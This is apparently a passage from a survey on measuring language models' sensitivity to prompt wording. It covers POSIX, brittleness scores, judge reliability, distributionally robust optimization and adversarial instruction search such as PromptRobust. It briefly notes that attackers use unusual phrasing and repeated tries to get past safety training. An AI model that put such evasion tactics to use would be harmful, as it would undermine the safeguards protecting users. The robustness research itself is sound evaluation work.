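A model that gives the same wrong answer to every variant is less sensitive than one that gives a different wrong answer each time, but accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, therefore proposed an index that ignores the correct answer and uses the probabilities of the model's own responses. For *N* versions of a prompt, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with responses *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is

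$$\psi = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} d_{ij}}{N(N-1)}, \qquad d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i) - \log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

Here *Lⱼ* is the number of tokens in response *yⱼ*. Each *dᵢⱼ* compares the probability of a response given the prompt that produced it with its probability given another version of that prompt. If the wording made no difference, every *dᵢⱼ* would be 0.

Suppose a prompt has two versions. The response to version 1 has two tokens, and its probability is 0.4 after version 1 and 0.1 after version 2. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 1.39, or 0.69 per token. The response to version 2 has four tokens, and its probability is 0.2 after version 2 and 0.1 after version 1. Those logarithms differ by 0.69, or 0.17 per token. The two per-token differences add up to 0.87, and dividing by *N*(*N* − 1) = 2 gives 0.43. A model's POSIX is the average of this value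 over all the questions in a dataset.

The index generally rises when the responses are more varied or differ more in meaning. It also rises when the response stays the same but the model's confidence in it changes. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, it was 0.08 for spelling errors, 0.16 for rewordings and 1.12 for different templates, which corresponds to probabilities changing by a factor of about three per token. On open-ended requests, rewording affected the same model most, at 0.25. Instruction tuning did not reliably lower the index. For OLMo 7B on MMLU, the value for spelling errors rose from 0.20 to 0.53 after tuning.

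A model that always gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence has a perfect POSIX of 0, so a low score doesn't mean that a model is good. The score can also be high when the content hasn't changed because, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge, two responses can mean the same thing and still have very different probabilities. This may partly explain their high scores for templates on multiple-choice questions, if some templates lead the model to write the same choice in another form. Calculating POSIX also requires the probability of a given response after a different prompt, which many commercial services don't provide.

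### Splitting the variance between questions and prompts

Some questions are hard for a model however they are worded, so Romanou and colleagues split the variance in the results into a part due to the question's difficulty and a part due to the prompt.

Let *Yᵢⱼ* be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in version *j*, and 0 if not. Let *pᵢ* be the share of versions in which it gets question *i* right, and *p* its overall accuracy. The distance of any result from the overall accuracy has two parts:

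$$Y_{ij}-p = (p_i-p) + (Y_{ij}-p_i)$$

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. For any one question, the results lie above and below their own average *pᵢ* by equal amounts in total, so the products average to zero. And since every result is 0 or 1, the average squared distance from *pᵢ* is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Averaging over all *n* questions leaves

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-p)^2}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

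The four questions in the example have success rates of 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so *p* = 0.5625.

- The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246.
- The item part is (0.191 + 0.316 + 0.004 + 0.035) / 4 = 0.137.
- The prompt part is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.1875) / 4 = 0.109.

The prompt part is 44% of the total variance. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. To score a model on several benchmarks, they divide the sum of the prompt parts by the sum of the total variances.

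This calculation attributes every change within a question to the prompt, but a model's answer to the *same* prompt can also vary between runs, because software usually draws its tokens at random. A model with a 50% chance of answering question 3 correctly and a 75% chance for question 4, regardless of the wording, could easily produce the table above, and the whole prompt part would then be sampling noise.

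Running each prompt several times solves this problem. If *qᵢⱼ* is the model's chance of answering version *j* of question *i* correctly, the variance within a question is the variance of *qᵢⱼ* across versions plus the average of *qᵢⱼ*(1 − *qᵢⱼ*), which is the noise. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they describe the variance they attribute to prompts as an upper bound.

The brittleness score can also be high for a model that is almost always right. Compare two models that answer 100 questions in four versions each:

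| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right in every version | 98 questions | 40 questions |
| Wrong in every version | none | 40 questions |
| Mixed results | 2 questions, right in 3 of 4 versions | 20 questions, right in 2 of 4 versions |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 50% |
| Total variance | 0.0050 | 0.25 |
| Prompt part | 0.0038 | 0.05 |
| Brittleness score | 75% | 20% |

Model A has the higher sensitivity score because it has no consistently hard questions, so nearly all of its small variance comes from the two mixed questions. It is still far more reliable than model B. Researchers should report the amount of variance due to the prompt along with the percentage, because the amount makes this difference clear.

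### Separating the effect of wording from chance

The simplest control for sampling noise is to repeat the identical prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this with language models that grade texts. It measured how often a model gave the same verdict under two wordings of the instructions, then compared that with how often the model gave the same verdict when the wording stayed the same. When Llama 3 8B rated the coherence of summaries, it gave the same rating 67% of the time across wordings and 100% of the time on a repeat, so changing the wording lowered agreement by 33 percentage points.

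Noise can also make a model look *less* sensitive than it is. On the same task, the ratings from one setup of DeepSeek V4 Flash matched only 63% of the time, whether the prompt was reworded or simply repeated. The difference is zero, but the ratings were already so inconsistent that rewording had little agreement left to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions when a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

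Verdicts either match or they don't, but free text needs a different comparison. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether an alteration changes the distribution of a model's responses:

1. They sample *k* responses to the original prompt and *k* to the altered one.
2. They convert each response to an embedding and calculate how similar the responses are in pairs. One set of similarities compares the original responses with each other, and the other compares original responses with altered ones.
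3. They measure how much the two sets differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they have the same distribution. This is the effect size.
4. They shuffle all 2*k* responses, divide them at random into two groups and repeat the calculation, many times over.

If the alteration has no effect, the real grouping of responses by prompt should look like a typical random one. The *p*-value is (1 + *m*) / (1 + *B*), where *B* is the number of shuffles and *m* is the number that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. If 12 of 999 shuffles did so, *p* is 13/1000, or 0.013.

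A small *p*-value indicates that the responses changed, not that they got worse. With enough samples, even a trivial change in style can be significant, so the effect size matters too. A large *p*-value means only that this test found no change in meaning, and embeddings may miss small but important differences, such as a changed number in a dose.

On a conference poster, Rauba and colleagues reported altering prompts in ways that should affect the response and in ways that shouldn't. When they allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, their test detected from 2% (Gemma 2 9B) to 23% (Mistral 7B) of the changes that should matter. They treat these rates as measures of the models, but the test may also have lacked the power to detect real changes. Either way, a non-significant result from this test is weak evidence that a model is robust.

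### The politeness study and its 50 questions

News of small prompt effects often comes from small tests. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that GPT-4o answered better when the prompt was rude. They put phrases of five levels of politeness before 50 multiple-choice questions, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and ran each level ten times:

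| Tone | Average accuracy | Range over ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very polite | 80.8% | 80–82% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 80–82% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 82–84% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 82–84% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82–86% |

The 4-point difference between the extremes is two questions per run, an average of 42.4 correct answers instead of 40.4. Dobariya and Kumar found it highly significant, but their t-test compared ten runs of one tone with ten runs of another, all on the same 50 questions. The test therefore shows that the difference is repeatable on those questions, but not that rudeness would help on others.

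*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, from data noise, which arises because a test includes only some of the questions it could have included. Averaging over more runs reduces only the prediction noise.

With 50 questions and an accuracy of about 83%, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 50), or 5.3 points. Comparing the tones question by question is more precise, because both are tested on the same questions. But if rudeness corrected two answers and changed no others, the two changes would be like two coin tosses landing the same way, which happens half the time. Wang estimates that a coding benchmark with 164 questions can typically detect differences between models of 2 to 4 points, even with question-by-question comparison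 and averaging over runs. Scaled to 50 questions, that would be about 4 to 7 points.

The answer key is another weakness. Dobariya and Kumar used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write the questions and generate an answer for each of the 250 prompts, and they describe no human check. One wrong answer in the key could have shifted the score for that prompt's tone by 2 points in every run.

Other results don't show a clear advantage for rudeness. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) describes earlier research in English, Chinese and Japanese in which impolite prompts generally lowered accuracy. A later paper with the same main title as Dobariya and Kumar's, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), describes a study in which neutral or very friendly prompts generally did better than very rude ones. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy with very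 polite prompts ranged from 87.7% to 89.8% over ten runs, even with 570 questions. A difference of a point or two between single runs would therefore mean little.

### "Flaw or Artifact?"

A new prompt template can change a model's score by changing how the model phrases its answers, even when their meaning stays the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies. Benchmark programs often score answers by rigid rules, such as word overlap with the expected answer. Under that rule, "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the expected answer is "50 years".

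The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The templates for multiple-choice questions varied the instructions, option labels and answer format. One asked for "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ended with "Response:". The researchers scored the results by the conventional rules and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

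On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge, it was 0.5 points. Rankings of the models also became more stable. These are the average rank correlations between templates, where 1 means that the ranking never changes, with the same models in both columns:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language-model judge |
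| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Llama 2 7B, from 2023, had a standard deviation of 14 points under conventional scoring and 2 points with the judge, so the improvement is not due to newer models.

However, the comparison on multiple-choice questions changes both what is scored and how it is scored. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options, while the judge read text that the model had written. If a template leads the model to start with "I have chosen", the probability of an option label at that point may be a poor indicator of its choice. Letting the model write its answer could therefore account for much of the improvement, even without a judge. On MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions was as stable as the judge,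 which supports this explanation.

Hua and colleagues also had three students grade 600 answers per benchmark, from one model under all 12 templates. The students mostly agreed with the judge, so the judge was probably not hiding large differences. But their grades also show how often individual results changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
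| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |

The paper presents these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But across all six benchmarks, the template changed whether the answer was correct for 27% of the questions. The average score was stable partly because gains and losses cancelled out. Some of the changes on GPQA probably came from guessing, since its questions are very hard for a model of Gemma 2's size.

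### Where the scoring objection does not apply

Rigid matching can't explain a drop when the answer is a number and the scoring program accepts every way of writing it. Faghih and colleagues scored mathematics answers this way, treating 0.25 and 1/4 as equal. On GSM8K, each of the 13 models averaged 3.3 to 6.4 points lower across the reworded versions than on the original wording. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7%.

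These drops may instead come from a few faulty rewordings, which would explain why the drops are similar for models of very different ability. People who checked about 1,250 of the rewordings agreed that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing as the original, depending on the benchmark, so some may have been faulty. The most common answer across a question's versions was almost as accurate as the answer to the original, at 93.6% for GPT-4.1, so the errors were usually confined to a minority of each question's versions. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged, but each model's accuracy on only the strictly checked questions would be more informative.

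The AIME problems that Golikov and colleagues encoded have whole-number answers, so the large drops on them can't come from correct synonyms being marked wrong either, although refusals and unfinished responses did contribute. Romanou and colleagues had models put a single letter inside an answer tag, and typos still lowered even the largest models' scores by several points. But tags don't entirely prevent scoring errors. When the prompt contained worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 11% on multiple-choice questions, well below chance, probably because the scoring program failed to find an answer in many of its responses.

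The objection is therefore strongest against the large spreads between templates, especially in studies that compare the probabilities of answer options. Hua and colleagues did not test typos, ciphers or reworded questions, so their results are much weaker evidence about those.

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the two problems can overlap. The researchers gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and varied the persona, instructions, item wording and answer option labels. Changing the instructions or labels shifted most models' responses more than rewording the persona or items did. The researchers measured responses using the probabilities of the option labels, and acknowledge that sampled answers might behave differently.

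They also found a case where low sensitivity was a bad sign. Llama 3.2 1B's output hardly changed when some parts of the prompt were altered, but it also hardly changed when the prompt gave a completely different persona. The model was apparently ignoring that text. A robustness test should therefore include some changes that *ought* to alter the answer.

### How reliable are the judges?

If a language model does the scoring, its own sensitivity becomes part of the measurement. Bellibatlu and colleagues present *JudgeSense* partly as a response to Hua's proposal. They tested 25 judges on 880 items, with two wordings of the instructions for each. After they subtracted the judges' disagreement with themselves, rewording reduced agreement by this much on average:

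| Task | Loss of agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

After the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and truth were clearly above the 2 points they considered meaningful. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent sets of instructions on ten questions. One judge chose the same response under both sets for eight questions, and another for seven.

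These results don't refute Hua and colleagues. Their judge only had to compare an answer with the correct one, which is easier than rating coherence, and on ARC-Challenge a second judge gave nearly the same scores. They also gave the judge the same instructions for every template on a given benchmark. The newer results are a stronger warning for studies of tasks with no correct answer, such as Zhou and colleagues' study, in which a model graded writing from 1 to 5.

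### Refusals, cut-off answers and faulty variants

A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer, as it did for Claude in Golikov and colleagues' study. *PSF-Med* instead excludes refusals, vague answers such as "possibly" and off-topic responses before it counts flips. This avoids treating a refusal as a reasoning error, but it can hide a real problem when a model answers the original question and refuses the reworded one. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from answers their program could not read. Claude Sonnet refused 25% of the requests to compare passages about COVID-19, and another 22% of its outputs were unreadable. A single error rate would have combined these two problems, which have different remedies.

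Cut-off answers are easy to mistake for wrong ones, as in the tests with encoded AIME problems. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every judge the same limit of 1,024 tokens, because a tighter limit for some judges would have cut off those that write an introduction first. They did not measure how many answers this prevented from being cut off. Reporting the share of unfinished responses for the original and altered prompts would show whether the limit contributed to a drop.

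Alterations can also damage the question. Romanou and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare 2,400 altered questions with their originals, and it found only five that had lost essential information. In some of these, the alteration had split the phrase "greater than" or deleted a small word such as "of" between two quantities. Five is far too few to explain a drop of several points. However, GPT-5 saw each original next to its altered version, which makes it easier to recognise what a damaged word was meant to be. Asking people to answer the altered questions without seeing the originals would be a stricter check.

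When Romanou and colleagues split words in the prompts for programming tasks, models copied the broken names into their code and wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The code could not run, which is a real failure for a user, but its logic was right and the error came from copying the names.

Using a model to reword questions can also make a drop look too small, because models tend to write clear, standard sentences. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2 to 3 points higher on questions that GPT-4o had reworded than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the new wording may be easier, or that models may do better with text written by models. Rewordings by people with different writing habits would better show how a model handles the prompts it receives in practice.

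## How distributional robustness differs from adversarial robustness

A model can answer nearly every misspelled question correctly and still fail whenever someone searches for a misspelling that confuses it. Distributional robustness concerns the model's average accuracy on ordinary typos, and adversarial robustness its accuracy on the worst ones. The field of distributionally robust optimization connects the two.

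### Three kinds of expected loss

Let *x* be a prompt, *y* its correct answer and ℓ(*x*, *y*) the model's loss, which is 0 if it answers correctly and 1 if it doesn't. The average loss is then the error rate. Let *P* be a reference distribution of prompts with their answers. Researchers can calculate three error rates:

$$R_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \ell(x',y)\Big]$$

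$$R_{\text{DRO}} = \max_{Q:\;D(Q,P)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over prompts and answers drawn from the distribution next to it.

- The *shifted loss* is the error rate on one other distribution *Q*, such as the same questions with random typos.
- The *adversarial loss* uses a set *B*(*x*) of permitted variants of each prompt, including the prompt itself. It takes the worst variant *x′* of each prompt and then averages over the prompts. The correct answer stays the same.
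- The *DRO loss* uses a measure *D* of how far apart two distributions are, and a limit *r*. It is the highest error rate on any distribution within that limit of *P*.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe distributionally robust optimization (DRO) as looking for the decision that performs best under the worst distribution in a given set. They credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. For language models, the decision can be the choice of parameters, as in Michel's training experiments, or of a prompt. Testing a finished model requires only the worst-case error rate.

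The worst-case losses are upper bounds on the shifted loss. If *Q* lies within the limit *r*, the error rate on *Q* can't exceed the DRO loss. If a typo program produces only variants in *B*(*x*), the error rate on its output can't exceed the adversarial loss. But these bounds may be far too high to be informative. Michel points out that the set of distributions must include the shifts that matter without being overly pessimistic, and that many standard sets contain distributions unlike any real shift.

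In work on training, *P* is the training distribution, but in tests of altered prompts it is usually the set of original benchmark questions. A variant can then fall outside the training distribution even if it is very close to *P*, and one far from *P* can resemble ordinary web text.

### Which new prompts a distance allows

One common choice for *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Writing *z* for a prompt together with its answer, it is

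$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_{z} Q(z)\,\log\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}$$

The distributions *Q* whose KL divergence from *P* is at most *r* form a *ball* around *P*. The divergence is infinite if *Q* gives any probability to something that has none under *P*, so every distribution in the ball only reweights what *P* already contains.

Suppose a model fails on 5% of the prompts in *P*. A distribution that raises the share of those prompts to 20% has a KL divergence from *P* of 0.2 × log(0.2/0.05) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.95), or 0.14. With *r* = 0.14, the DRO loss is therefore 20%. But if *P* is a benchmark in plain English, no distribution in a KL ball around it includes prompts in cipher, however large *r* is. Even if ciphers had a probability of one in a trillion under *P*, a distribution with 20% ciphers would have a KL divergence of about 5, which is 36 times *r*.

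KL divergence is not symmetric, and Kuhn and colleagues treat the reversed version, KL(*P*, *Q*), as a separate case, which does allow new prompts. Replacing 20% of *P* with new prompts gives a divergence of −log(0.8), or 0.22. The divergence is the same whether the new prompts have one extra typo or are in cipher, so it doesn't reflect how unusual they are.

A *Wasserstein distance* is built from distances between individual prompts, so it allows *Q* to contain prompts that never occur in *P*. Kuhn and colleagues compare it to the effort of moving one pile of sand into the shape of another. For text, the distance between two prompts could be the number of characters that someone has to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The 1-Wasserstein distance is then the smallest *average* number of edits that turns *P* into *Q*. If this distance is limited to 0.1, *Q* could have one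 typo in 10% of the prompts or ten typos in 1% of them.

The strictest version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, limits the *largest* number of edits. With *r* = 1, every prompt may have one typo and none may have two. If the answers also stay fixed, the DRO loss equals the adversarial loss, where *B*(*x*) contains everything within *r* edits of *x*. The proof has two steps:

1. Every distribution in the ball comes from moving each prompt by at most *r* edits. Wherever a prompt lands, its loss is no higher than that of its worst permitted variant, so the DRO loss can't exceed the adversarial loss.
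2. Moving every prompt to its worst variant produces a distribution that is itself in the ball. Its error rate is the adversarial loss, so the DRO loss can't be lower either.

Kuhn and colleagues prove this equivalence for real-valued inputs in a bounded region, but the same steps work for text if each prompt has a finite number of permitted variants. *Adversarial flows* (2024) keeps the answers fixed by making the distance infinite whenever probability moves from one answer to another. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states the same equivalence for classifiers. Balls based on KL and related divergences don't seem to have a strong theoretical connection with adversarial training, according to *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020).

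For language, the hard part is choosing the distance. Changing "big" to "large" takes four character edits and usually keeps the meaning, while changing "Is 7 greater than 5?" to "Is 3 greater than 5?" takes only one and reverses the answer, so the adversarial loss would count a correct "no" as an error. Michel notes that there is no standard measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning, and so no straightforward distance between distributions of sentences. Researchers usually define *B*(*x*) by a rule or a list of rewordings and check the results separately.

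### Three models with the same average

Suppose three models each answer a large set of questions in 20 layouts, and all three have an average accuracy of 95%:

| | Each version fails independently 5% of the time | The same 5% of questions always fail | One layout always fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy with the worst layout | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Questions answered correctly in all 20 layouts | 36% | 95% | 0% |

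The 36% is 0.95²⁰. The bottom row is one minus the adversarial loss, where the permitted set is the 20 layouts of a question. The middle row is one minus a DRO loss over 20 distributions, one for each layout. FormatSpread estimates this kind of worst case. Accuracy cannot rise from one row to the next, because an opponent who picks a layout for each question has more choices than one who must use the same layout for all of them.

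The three models are equally reliable for a user who asks one question in a random layout. Their reliability differs for a developer who has to settle on one layout, and it differs in another way for anyone facing an opponent who can try all 20. If the opponent could try 100 layouts, the 36% would fall to 0.6%. Independent failures may also come from sampling noise rather than layout, so a search should repeat any prompt that fails.

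### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured a case between average and adversarial performance. They took a small benchmark of varied user requests, had GPT-4 reword each one ten times, and corrected the rewordings by hand so that they were fluent and kept the meaning. A judge model compared each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the estimated probability that the tested model's response wins, so 50% means that the two are equally good. For each request, the researchers recorded the lowest, average and highest score over the eleven wordings, then averaged over the requests:

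| Model | Original wording | Worst wording | Average | Best wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.6% | 5.4% | 19.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2% | 9.4% | 29.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6% | 8.7% | 31.0% | 62.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5% | 5.4% | 20.0% | 39.9% |

As in an adversarial attack, the worst wording depends on the request and the model, and the researchers could identify it only after seeing the scores. But they picked it from a fixed list of natural sentences that nobody had tailored to the model. The worst-wording score therefore measures how the model performs for a very unlucky user rather than against a determined attacker.

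The lowest of eleven scores would be well below the average even if the differences between wordings were random. Eleven draws from a normal distribution span about 3.2 standard deviations on average. For Llama 2 70B, the standard deviation between wordings was 15.6 points, which would give a gap of about 50 points between best and worst. The actual gap was 45 points, so it adds little information beyond the standard deviation. Part of both the gap and the standard deviation may come from chance in the responses or in the judge's verdicts.

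Cao and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not more robust, since the standard deviation of scores rose from 13.3 points for Llama 2 7B to 15.6 for the 70B model. That is weak evidence, because the smaller model's scores were closer to zero and had less room to vary. The larger model scored higher even with its worst wordings.

Different models rarely had the same worst wording. The three Llama 2 models shared one for 2% of the requests and the two Gemma models for 13%, compared with about 0.8% and 9% if each model's worst wording were random. The models' full rankings of the wordings agreed only slightly more than unrelated rankings would. Kendall's *W* was 0.55 for the two Gemma models, which the paper counts as strong agreement, but two unrelated rankings have an average *W* of 0.5. For all seven models it was 0.24, compared with 0.14 for unrelated rankings.

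Knowing the worst wording for one model therefore helps little in predicting the worst wording for another. Cao and colleagues infer that each model has its own weaknesses. They may be right, but the worst wordings for different models would overlap about as little if they were mostly due to chance.

### One typo in two tests

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has 21 pairs of neighbouring letters within its words, and swapping any pair creates a typo. Suppose a model answers correctly with 20 of these typos but fails on "captial". A program that swaps a random pair will make the model fail about 5% of the time, while a program that tries all 21 swaps will always find the failure. The two tests differ only in how they choose the typo.

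| Test | Who chooses the variant | What they know about the model | What the result supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random typos | A program, in advance | Nothing | An estimate of accuracy for users who make similar typos |
| Worst layout for a whole benchmark | Someone comparing layouts | Its score with each layout | The lowest accuracy a developer risks by using one of these layouts untested |
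| Worst of a fixed list of rewordings | Researchers, afterwards | Its result on every rewording | The lowest accuracy if each user happens on the worst wording in the list |
| Search for failures | A program that keeps trying | Its responses so far | Proof that failing variants exist |

An adversarial search can find a failure, but it doesn't measure how often users will encounter it. If the search finds no failure, a different method or a longer search might still find one, unless this search tried every permitted variant. Random testing gives an error rate with a margin of error, but only for the mix of typos in the test, and users with a different keyboard or first language may make different typos.

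### Searching for harmful instructions

The best-known search of this kind for language models is a benchmark formerly called PromptBench. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, altered the instruction for a task, such as a request to classify film reviews, and left the reviews unchanged. If *I* is the instruction, δ a change to it and *C* the set of permitted changes, the aim of the search is

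$$\max_{\delta\in C}\;\sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big([I+\delta,\;x],\,y\big)$$

The brackets join the altered instruction and the input *x* into one prompt. The maximum is outside the sum, so the same altered instruction has to work against all the inputs. In the adversarial loss, the maximum is inside the average, so each question can be changed differently. In this respect, the search is closer to finding the prompt layout that gives the worst score on a benchmark than to attacking each question separately.

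The researchers adapted existing attack programs that need only a model's responses. Creating one altered instruction took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. These were the average drops over 13 datasets, as a share of the original performance:

| Method | Change to the instruction | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BertAttack | Words replaced by similar ones | 33% |
| TextFooler | Words replaced by similar ones | 31% |
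| Translation | Instruction written in one of six languages, then translated into English | 22% |
| TextBugger | Typos | 21% |
| DeepWordBug | Typos | 17% |
| CheckList | Random letters and digits added | 12% |
| StressTest | Phrases such as "and true is true" added | 11% |

The differences between models were larger. Vicuna lost 69% of its performance and Llama 2 13B lost 51%, compared with 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for UL2, an older Google model.

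Zhu and colleagues say they meant to imitate mistakes that users might make, not to attack the models. The altered instructions may well be plausible, and at least 85% of the people who judged them found them acceptable. But typos that a program found after many attempts aren't typical, even if they're plausible, so the 17% and 21% drops don't measure how much ordinary typos lower performance. The researchers also started with the three best-performing instructions of each type. Some of those probably scored well partly by luck, in which case even a harmless change would lower their scores a little on average.

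GPT-4's result illustrates how much the measured loss depends on which model the search targeted. Its performance fell by only 8%, but the researchers tested it with instructions that had worked against ChatGPT, because a search against GPT-4 itself would have been too expensive. Those same instructions lowered the performance of UL2 and Flan-T5-large by at most 8% on average, whichever method had produced them. The instructions BertAttack found against UL2 even improved Vicuna's performance by 70% on average. GPT-4's small drop is therefore no evidence that it would have withstood a search that targeted it, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

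Attackers also use unfamiliar phrasing to get around a language model's safety training. Because they can keep trying until something works, the model's average performance is a poor guide to the risk that an attack will succeed.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

A model that answers correctly for every variant in *B*(*x*) will also do well on any mixture of those variants. This doesn't guarantee that it will do well on prompts outside the set, such as dialects or ciphers when the set contains only single typos. Robustness within the set may still help with such prompts in practice, but the largest study of whether it does is about images.

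Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 models trained to recognise objects in photographs. They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, since better models tend to do better on every test. They plotted accuracy on new test images against accuracy on the original ones and fitted a line to the models that had no special training for robustness. Let β(*a*) be the accuracy that this line predicts on the new images for a model with accuracy *a* on the originals. The *effective robustness* of a model *f* is then

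$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the original images and acc₂ its accuracy on the new ones. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 70% and 80%, respectively, their effective robustness is +5 and −4 points. The other model is still slightly more accurate on the new images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is the change in acc₂ when a particular method is added to a model.

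Resistance to adversarial pixel changes had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. Accuracy on images with artificial noise, blur or fog correlated only slightly more (0.24). Training on more varied images helped most consistently, but the gains were small.

The exceptions included two sets of video frames, on which adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. But each model's score there is based on the worst of several nearly identical frames, which makes the test close to an adversarial one. The training also lowered overall accuracy, and relative robustness was negative on average. On pictures of objects in other forms, such as paintings and sculptures, one adversarially trained model improved in both effective and relative robustness.

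Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found a similar result for text in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 models, most of them fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The tests used 15 other datasets, including questions about product reviews, news and medical articles. Two fine-tuning methods that use adversarial training, RXF and FreeLB, did not noticeably improve scores on these datasets beyond what the usual trend predicts from a model's SQuAD score.

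Models had higher effective robustness when prompted with a few worked examples, or none, than when fine-tuned. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model with examples in the prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Fine-tuning GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 also lowered their effective robustness. These results concern new questions from new sources, so they may not apply to altered versions of the same question.

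Few studies have measured both kinds of robustness in the language models that people use as assistants. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 evaluation of ChatGPT and other models by Jindong Wang and others. The evaluation tested the models on unfamiliar text, using product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and medical diagnosis problems from DDXPlus, and found that performance was still far from perfect. But weak performance on both kinds of test would not show that one kind of robustness leads to the other.

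Yang and colleagues looked for that connection in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B. They tested unfamiliar text with the same two datasets, and attacks with PromptRobust and another adversarial benchmark. They also tried two ways of cleaning up the input before the model answers. One has a model find and correct suspicious words, and the other rewrites the text to resemble given examples. If the two kinds of robustness were connected, a method that helped against attacks should also have helped with unfamiliar text.

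The relationship between adversarial and distributional robustness was roughly neutral for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B and positive for Mixtral. For the 13B model, correcting suspicious words lowered accuracy on PromptRobust from 77% to 58% but raised it on the Flipkart reviews from 76% to 81%.

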